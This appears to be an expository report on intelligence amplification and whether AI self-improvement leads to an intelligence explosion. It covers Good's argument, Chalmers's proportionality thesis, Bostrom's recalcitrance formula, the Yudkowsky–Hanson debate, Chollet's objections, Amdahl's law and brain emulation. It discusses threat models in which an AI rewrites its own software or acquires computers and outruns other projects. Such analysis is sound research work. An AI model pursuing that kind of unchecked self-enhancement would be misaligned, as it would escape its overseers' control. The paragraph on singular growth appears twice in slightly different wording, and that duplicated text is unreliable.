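# Returns on cognitive investment and the growth of self-enhancing minds

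## What intelligence amplification means and how growth is described

Intelligence amplification is any increase in a mind's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from tools, biology, brain emulation or the redesign of the mind itself. Writing and pocket calculators both amplify intelligence in this sense. A mind can use the ability it has gained to find further gains, which is called cognitive reinvestment. Successive gains may get larger, so that ability compounds, or they may shrink as the easy improvements run out, or come in irregular bursts.

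The term "intelligence amplification" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he argued that waiting for a genius to solve society's hardest problems would achieve little, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought the Romans had faced the same limit with muscle. They could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers harnessed steam. A workman of the 1950s commanded a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give a thinker an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, since IQ scores only rank people against a population and can't be multiplied like horsepower.

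Ashby decided that such a machine should amplify selection. Producing possible answers is easy, and the hard part is picking the right one. He calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as binary code, they spell out a short trigonometric equation more than 100,000 times a second. Critics would object that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby replied that selection can work in two stages. When a man chooses between two plumbers, he makes a one-bit selection. This leads his secretary to find that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby had also built a device that worked this way, called the Homeostat. It tried settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until its four needles came to rest at the centre, and he had not foreseen which settings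 would do it. The device demonstrated the principle, though on a very easy problem.

A gardener's sieve, an amplifier in Ashby's sense, sorts more stones than the gardener could sort by hand, but it does not help to make a finer sieve. Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, added the missing feedback loop, in which an amplifier helps to make a better one, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to raise people's capability to understand and solve complex problems, and he treated a person together with language, tools, methods and training as one system. He used Ashby's term to mean that the system as a whole has the amplified intelligence, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

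Douglas Engelbart expected that an improvement in one part of the system could set off others. He imagined a writing machine that copies and rearranges text, much like a later word processor. Its owner could draft thoughts in any order, rearrange them easily, and so adopt ways of working that had been too laborious before.

Engelbart's research plan put this to use. A group of four to six people would build tools for computer programmers and try to get better at the kind of programming their own research required. Programming suited the plan because progress is easy to see, since a program either runs or does not, and because every success would speed up the project. The group would pursue the quickest gains first and use them to reach the harder ones. If nothing obvious had improved after a year or so, it would adopt more careful scientific methods. Later, one team would go on improving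 the researchers' own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for the outside world. Engelbart thought the first phase could probably spiral upwards indefinitely. This was a hypothesis with a proposal for testing it, and it leaves open the central question of how much each cycle adds compared with the one before.

Engelbart worked on only one of the routes to a more capable mind:

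- External tools, from written notation to computers, leave the brain alone and improve what a person can do with it.
- Drugs and genetic changes act on the brain's biology, and where the genetic change comes before birth its benefit waits until the child has grown up.
- Brain-computer interfaces connect nerve cells to electronics, in the hope of moving information faster than eyes and fingers allow.
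- Brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a particular brain in software, which nobody has yet done for a human being.
- Machine intelligence can redesign itself or help to build its successors; this is recursive self-improvement, at any degree of automation, and it is the route behind I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion".

### Four things that can grow

"More intelligence" can mean several things. A mind can become faster, completing more steps of thought in an hour. There can be more minds, as when many copies of one program work at once. A single mind can become larger, with more memory and computation available to it. Its thinking can also improve in quality, through better methods, concepts and judgement about what to try. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers much of this list when it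 describes future AI systems that "outnumber, outpace, and outperform" people. Size overlaps with speed and quality, because a mind can use extra memory and computation to think faster or to think better.

The four are not interchangeable. Ashby illustrated the difference between speed and quality with a problem that has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A searcher who must test every combination faces 100 to the power 1,000 of them, which would take roughly 10^1993 years at one test a second. A machine that tests a million combinations every microsecond is a trillion times faster, but it still needs roughly 10^1981 years. If the searcher can instead settle each component separately, only 100,000 tests remain, which take a little over a day at one per second. The example is extreme, and the better method works only where a problem can be divided into parts that can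 be solved separately. Ashby believed that many social and economic problems can be partly divided in this way, but conceded that nobody had explored the matter properly. On a task that simply requires a long fixed calculation, a machine that is a trillion times faster finishes in a trillionth of the time.

The number of researchers also needs to be distinguished from their quality. Standard economic models of research add researchers up in units of effectiveness, so enough weak ones always equal a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection relies on intuition rather than measurement, but it seems right for tasks that none of the students can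 do. Tadepalli therefore tracks both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Running more copies helps with efficiency but does not increase capability.

Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that several recent models treat computational efficiency as the quantity that grows. Strictly, they describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the supply of AI labour rises rapidly while each AI worker stays as clever as before. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but they do not model an explosion of intelligence itself.

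### Returns and the shapes of growth

Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more staff raises a laboratory's output by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by about 1.4.

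For a mind that improves itself, the input is its present ability, A, and the output is the pace at which A rises. The simplest law, which Ord takes as his starting point, makes that pace proportional to a power of A:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant that scales the pace, and p is the elasticity of the pace with respect to ability. (Ord writes the exponent as r, which much of the AI literature uses for the returns to research effort, a different quantity.) Returns are constant when doubling A doubles the pace (p = 1), increasing when it more than doubles the pace (p above 1), and diminishing when it less than doubles the pace (p below 1). Economists' equation for research output has more terms, but the dividing line is still 1.

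The table illustrates the difference with an example in which ability starts at 1. In the first five rows, the mind completes its loop once a year, with k = 1, and adds the stated amount to its ability each time. In the last row, it improves continuously.

| Rule for the gain | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 ÷ A (p = −1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
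| Add 1 (p = 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Add √A (p = ½) | 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Add A (p = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Add A² (p = 2) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |
| Continuous, at a rate of A² ÷ 6 (p = 2) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The first three rows all show diminishing returns. Ability keeps rising, but its percentage growth falls. In the second row, linear growth, the mind improves by 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent by the fifth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this regime "fizzling out", but under a law of this kind diminishing returns alone never stop growth. A plateau requires an additional constraint, such as a ceiling on the mind's ability.

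The fourth row shows exponential growth, in which the quantity grows by the same percentage every year and so doubles at regular intervals. In the fifth row, the percentage rises from 100 to 200 to 600, so growth is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it happens while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay fixed. They add that an elasticity above 1 today may not stay above 1, so a mind's growth could speed up for a while and then slow down.

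The last row shows singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It is the lowest row in the table up to year 4 and only matches linear growth at year 5. But the first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six years. Ability is 12 halfway through the sixth year and 60 a little over a month before the end, and at year 6 the formula gives no finite value. The slow start comes from the small constant I chose for k, not from the law itself.

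The last row shows singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It is the lowest row in the table from year 1 to year 4, and at year 5 it only equals linear growth. But each doubling takes half as long as the one before (three years, then a year and a half, then nine months), so infinitely many doublings fit into six years. Ability is 12 halfway through the sixth year and 60 about five weeks before the end, and at year 6 the formula gives no finite value. The slow start comes from the small constant, one sixth, and not from the exponent.

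The last two rows both have an exponent of 2, but only one reaches infinity. Ord explains that with yearly steps, only finitely many steps come before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however fast it grows. Singular growth requires rounds of improvement that shorten towards zero. Even continuous improvement can outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity. If A grows at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm, it becomes an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. The simple power law leaves out this possibility, because under it every exponent above 1 leads to infinity.

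The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so measured in odds the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI progress "is exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies the unit. Singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises to infinity also rises to infinity, but it can disappear on a scale with a maximum. For example, a system's average time between errors becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 per cent, even if nothing unusual has happened to the system.

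### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

The term "intelligence explosion" has two senses. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Tadepalli defines a software-driven explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration, and notes that in his model this definition covers the same cases as the one based on infinity. That agreement depends on improvement being continuous and following power laws, so it would not hold if improvement came in yearly steps, as in Ord's model. This report uses "intelligence explosion" in the first sense and calls growth to infinity in finite time "singular growth".

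People often argue at cross purposes because they confuse the two senses. Showing that no physical process reaches infinity refutes a forecast that hardly anyone makes. Ord is not sure that a single researcher in the field expects it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Chan et al., 2026), a mathematical study of when such a blow-up would occur, treats the infinity in its equations as the point where the model breaks down. An explosion in the first sense does not require growth to keep accelerating. If AI raised the pace of progress tenfold and the pace then held steady, five years of advances would arrive in six months.

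## The argument from self-enhancement to an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

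Good's argument takes only three sentences and relies on steps that he did not write down. With those steps added, it has four premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a better machine than itself.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligence for the series to continue at the same pace or faster.
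4. The machines use this ability, and nothing else holds them back.

If all four hold, machine intelligence soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good tried to support premise 1. He thought designers would first need to understand more about the brain or thought, and he proposed a theory of how assemblies of brain cells store meaning and memory. Premise 2 follows almost directly from his definition. He gave no argument for premise 3. Knowing that a machine could design better machines is not enough to know how much better they would be.

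The outcome depends on the size of each improvement. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, that the successor designs one 5 per cent more intelligent again, and that the improvement keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. If each improvement stays at 10 per cent, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

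### How much each gain must buy

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His version starts with a machine that is more intelligent than any human and exceeds its creator by some amount, δ. If each machine can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows decades for this step, and he covers premise 4 by exempting cases in which a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops the work.

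Chalmers thought that an opponent would do best to attack the proportionality thesis, and he described three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, as in his example of successive gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Or intelligence may correlate poorly with design ability. He therefore offered a weaker thesis, which has to hold only for one class of systems and for perhaps a hundred steps.

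The argument also depends on how a mind is built. Better brain emulation, for instance, would eventually produce only a more faithful copy of a human mind, so raising its intelligence would require another method. The argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities will rise with that ability to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers found such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

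His evidence for the thesis is thin. He argued that relatively small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns hold up over a long series of discoveries. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms weaken premise 3, and both seem right to the extent that one example can't establish a general law.

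The closest thing to an answer predates Thorstad's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) responded to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had pointed out that a series of shrinking gains converges to a limit. Chalmers first noted that his steps are by definition no smaller than δ, but someone must still show that the next step of that size is possible. His better reply was that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods, so they would not have to rely on ever smaller gains from an old one. He also thought it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement above the human level, but they don't show how hard each further improvement would be. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had concentrated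 on the thesis.

He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers's explanation is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can absorb. Machine design may well differ in these respects, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone is not enough to establish that an intelligence explosion would occur.

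Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expressed the problem as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the optimization power applied to it, divided by its recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O ÷ R

I is the system's intelligence. Optimization power, O, is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance, R, is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. If the system later does most of the work, O becomes roughly proportional to I, and growth depends on how R changes as the system improves. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through the main cases:

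| When intelligence doubles, the cost of one more unit | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| doubles (R proportional to I) | constant | linear |
| stays the same (R constant) | proportional to I | exponential |
| halves (R proportional to 1 ÷ I) | proportional to I² | singular |

Chalmers's steady 10 per cent per generation belongs in the middle row if every generation takes equally long. Bostrom also considered the bottom row and supported it with an argument from the history of computing. If a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit must halve each time. If the system then takes over the work, the effort also doubles with each doubling of capacity, and the two effects together give the square in the table. According to Thorstad, intelligence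 in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

The weak point is the assumption of constant effort. Thorstad cites an estimate that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising. Hoffman notes that Bostrom mentioned the growing resources in a footnote. Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance: engineers could quickly simplify the first working brain emulation, an AI could absorb the Library of Congress, and a single software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad grants that the first two could bring quick gains but sees no reason why the gains should continue, and he considers the third a hope without evidence. I don't think Bostrom's formula itself answers Thorstad's point about chips, since it works equally well with rising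 recalcitrance.

### The comparison with a chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the missing premise as a question about investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what a mind gets back when it invests thought in larger or faster hardware, or in better ways of thinking. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

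When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. Each pull raised k closer to 1, and the neutron level climbed, then levelled off. The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

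The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction could not have sustained itself. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times in the two minutes that the real pile needed to double once. The speed of a loop therefore depends both on its returns and on its generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to help make the next one. Chalmers's thesis covers only the returns, and he had to add separately that later machines would run on faster hardware.

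Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. If returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, for example, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the yield to just 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually speed up a world economy that already grows exponentially, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
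- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the generation time is short. An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, and uses the gains to find further improvements.

Yudkowsky said that he was not offering the pile as evidence about minds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, whereas nobody knows how hard it is to improve a general mind. An intelligent system would also look for a way around an obstacle, which uranium cannot do when a control rod slows the reaction. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky also favoured the explosion, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve that historical evidence could contradict.

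### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view, roughly, to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two had argued about it in a series of blog posts in 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

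Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose plan to bootstrap a small research team was the closest real-life example of UberTool. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

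This weakens premise 3 for any single machine. If most of the ability to design machines lies outside the machine, making it more intelligent adds little to that ability. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding raises a related doubt about premise 2, arguing that new machines come from a large system and not from human ingenuity alone.

Yudkowsky replied that three factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. One is how much the competitors differ in design. Another is cumulative advantage, or how much winning makes it easier to win again. The third is what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He developed the point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argued that agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but people could not use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons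 or better low-level algorithms. An AI could make improvements of this kind to itself. On this view, Engelbart's loop was weak because the mouse did not change his brain.

Hanson was not sure that he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than teams of human toolmakers. Yudkowsky does seem to have found a real difference between the two cases. But being able to invest in one's own brain doesn't guarantee a high return, so his reply allows for premise 3 without establishing it. Hanson also expected fast growth. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that an economy with AI labour would take between a month and a year to double, which could easily compress years of progress into months. Their disagreement is largely about whether the progress happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

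Hoffman argued that one project can leave the others behind only if self-improvement is its fastest way to improve. If an AI could improve faster by working for customers and buying what it needs, its progress would still depend on everyone else's.

In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on software, which it writes for itself, and hardware, which it buys with its earnings. The elasticity of intelligence is α with respect to software and β with respect to hardware. The AI improves fastest if it spends a share α ÷ (α + β) of its effort on its own software and the rest on earning money. It therefore spends half its effort working for others if the two elasticities are equal, and a quarter if α is three times β. Cheaper hardware does not change these shares. Growth is exponential if α + β equals 1 and slower if the sum is less than 1. If the sum is greater than 1, intelligence becomes infinite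 in a finite time.

The model weakens premise 4, because a machine that can redesign itself may do better to put much of its effort into other things. However, the model assumes that nobody can buy software. If developers share or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI, and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep the algorithms secret, only the leading project can build on its discoveries, and something like Yudkowsky's scenario becomes plausible again. Hanson similarly observed that farming and industry produced less dominant winners than the earliest forms of life did, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

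### Whether a single mind can outdo a civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, emphasises the wider system more than Hanson does. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that no individual mind designs a greater one. His central claim, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), is that none of the billions of human brains has done so. He argues that if superhuman AI arrives, civilisation will have built it, using books, computers and the work of countless people, and that such an AI could no more design its own superior than any one of us could.

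The objection exposes a gap in premise 2. Good defines the machine as surpassing any one person, "however clever", but designing it would take a great many people, and a machine could surpass each of them individually without surpassing all of them working together.

Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), relies on the board game Go. No human could reinvent the game's strategy alone and then beat the masters, who learn from centuries of play. AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and learned by playing against itself, surpassed them in three days. So a single system can overtake the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation in at least one field, and Yudkowsky asks why AI design should be an exception. Go is a favourable case, though, because every game has a clear winner and the program can play as often as its hardware allows. Yudkowsky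 adds that it makes little practical difference whether we count the machine as one agent or a hundred. That seems a good reply to an argument about single brains, since a hundred cooperating copies would be a small research community.

Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. If he is right, there is no single scale for ranking machines, which the premises need. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it contains regularities. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a rule with that figure built in predicts it well from the start. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the figure from past flips, does about as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with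 a different bias. A person can go further and notice a repeating pattern in the flips. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the world we live in. I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves open whether more general minds are proportionately better at designing minds.

A later post by Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes the post and calls it "mostly wrong", though he agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height. A ceiling close to the human level would defeat premise 3. But the comparison doesn't show where the ceiling is, and Yudkowsky points out that a similar argument about chimpanzees would have ruled out human beings.

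### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. In Thorstad's example, an algorithm becomes at most ten times faster if nine-tenths of its running time can shrink to almost nothing and the other tenth can't shrink at all. Factories, mines and power supplies could delay better hardware in the same way, and physical laws set further limits. These constraints weaken premise 4.

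Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, as the world economy has done for centuries. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who must still wait for their experiments. He guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster rather than a thousand. Yet even Thorstad's tenfold limit, if it applied to research as a whole, would still allow an intelligence explosion in the broader sense, so bottlenecks of this kind are mainly an argument against singular growth.

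Chollet cites the history of science, which has advanced at a roughly linear pace even though each generation of scientists inherits better tools. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent decades but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single unified agent. He also offers world GDP as an example of a self-improving system that has grown exponentially. The GDP example refutes Chollet's broader claim that such systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. But steady exponential growth is the combustion scenario, with k just above 1, so the example gives little support to anything faster.

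Thorstad disputes a narrower claim than his paper's title suggests, namely that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often slows down. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, from 2019, has it leveling off at about 11 billion by 2100. This warning applies to anyone who extends a curve without explaining why it should continue, but it has less force against a forecast of a short burst of rapid progress.

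He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In games, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If so, premise 3 fails for a machine that improves only its hardware. The best reply is again about the choice of scale. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one measure of intelligence can disappear on another, and some of Thorstad's linear gains are in Elo ratings. This reply weakens the objection, but a defender of the argument still has to choose a measure and show that design ability keeps up with it.

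Thorstad's most direct challenge to premise 3 is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He says replacing human researchers with AI does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it. But he grants in a footnote that this claim concerns what a fixed amount of research effort yields, not how much effort AI can supply. He also acknowledges that several defenders of explosive growth already build diminishing productivity into their models. Harder problems slow the self-enhancement loop only if research effort does not grow faster than the difficulty, and the most direct way to increase that effort is to make minds faster or run more of them.

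## What faster or more numerous minds gain

If an engineer's mind ran a thousand times faster but were otherwise unchanged, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The engineer would start with the same knowledge and make the same kinds of mistakes. Nothing outside the engineer's head would speed up. Cell cultures would grow no faster, a chip factory would still take years to build, and a one-hour meeting with an ordinary colleague would feel like six weeks.

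Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation among the reasons even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much. Training also slows AI research, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. To a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human, three months would feel like 250 years. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding training methods that need less computation, but nobody knows how much either approach can help.

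### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer design gives the effect on a whole project. Let the project take one unit of time, and let f be the share of it that goes on thinking. The remaining share, 1 − f, goes on experiments, deliveries and waiting for other people. If thinking becomes S times faster, it takes f ÷ S instead of f, while the rest takes as long as before. The new total is 1 − f + f ÷ S, and so

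speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, faster thought can speed up a project by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the fraction of the project's original time spent thinking. If that fraction is 80 per cent and thought becomes a thousand times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008 of its original time, a speed-up of about 4.98 times. Infinitely fast thought would raise that only to five.

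| Share of the project that is thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 47.7 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science. In his example, AI makes 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, but the work as a whole goes only about 65 per cent faster. Under the same law, brains a thousand times faster would speed up AI research fiftyfold, as Yudkowsky guesses they might, only if thinking made up about 98 per cent of the research. That seems high for any field that depends on long experiments.

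But the law assumes that a faster mind does the same amount of thinking as before, and Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic. Suppose a project needs eight months of thinking and two months of experiments. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about six hours, and the two months of experiments feel like 167 years to the mind. It could use that time to study each result more closely, simulate part of the work and skip any experiment whose outcome it could predict. The experiments might then take one month instead of two, and the whole project would go about ten times as fast.

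Thought can replace experiment more in some fields than in others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks separately from the share of research tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. Amdahl's law describes the strictest case, in which no amount of extra thinking makes up for a missing experiment.

### Brain emulation

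Brain emulation would make it possible to increase the speed and number of minds without changing their quality, since the software would think as well or as badly as the person whose brain it reproduced. Carl Shulman, writing for MIRI, noted that a good enough emulation could replace a human in almost any cognitive task, whether or not it had mental states.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation. It lists three requirements for an emulation: recordings of the brain's activity, a reconstruction of its wiring, and a digital model that combines the two. The recordings are necessary because the wiring shows which neurons connect to which but doesn't fully show how they behave.

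By 2025 researchers had mapped the wiring of whole insect brains, but nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle to emulating brains is this shortage of data, more than hardware or algorithms. They think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, could be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

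The cost of mapping a mouse brain gives an idea of how much work remains. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping the wiring of all the mouse's 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years. The images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the connections traced by software would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Most of the cost is human labour, so better tracing software could reduce it a great deal.

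A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that human brain emulation might be feasible by mid-century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts it a few decades away. Both are informed guesses about a technology that does not yet work even for a fly. AI systems already run in many copies at once, so they will probably provide evidence on most of what follows long before any emulation does.

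### How cost sets speed and numbers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a world with cheap emulations, which he calls "ems". He assumes that engineers can copy ems and change their speed, but can't usefully reorganise them beyond a few small adjustments.

His central claim about hardware is that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A brain consists of many slow parts that work at the same time, so a computer with more processors can give each one fewer neurons to simulate and finish each moment of brain activity sooner. An em at a thousand times human speed would need about a thousand times as much hardware but would finish a day's work in under a minute and a half, so each unit of thought would cost about the same.

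In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates how far this proportionality extends. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, as Hanson assumes, an emulated brain would run about a million times faster than a human one. Hanson adds that expensive energy or cooling would reduce this speedup.

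According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an em running at half speed needs half the computing power but about the same amount of memory. Once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing the em further saves little money.

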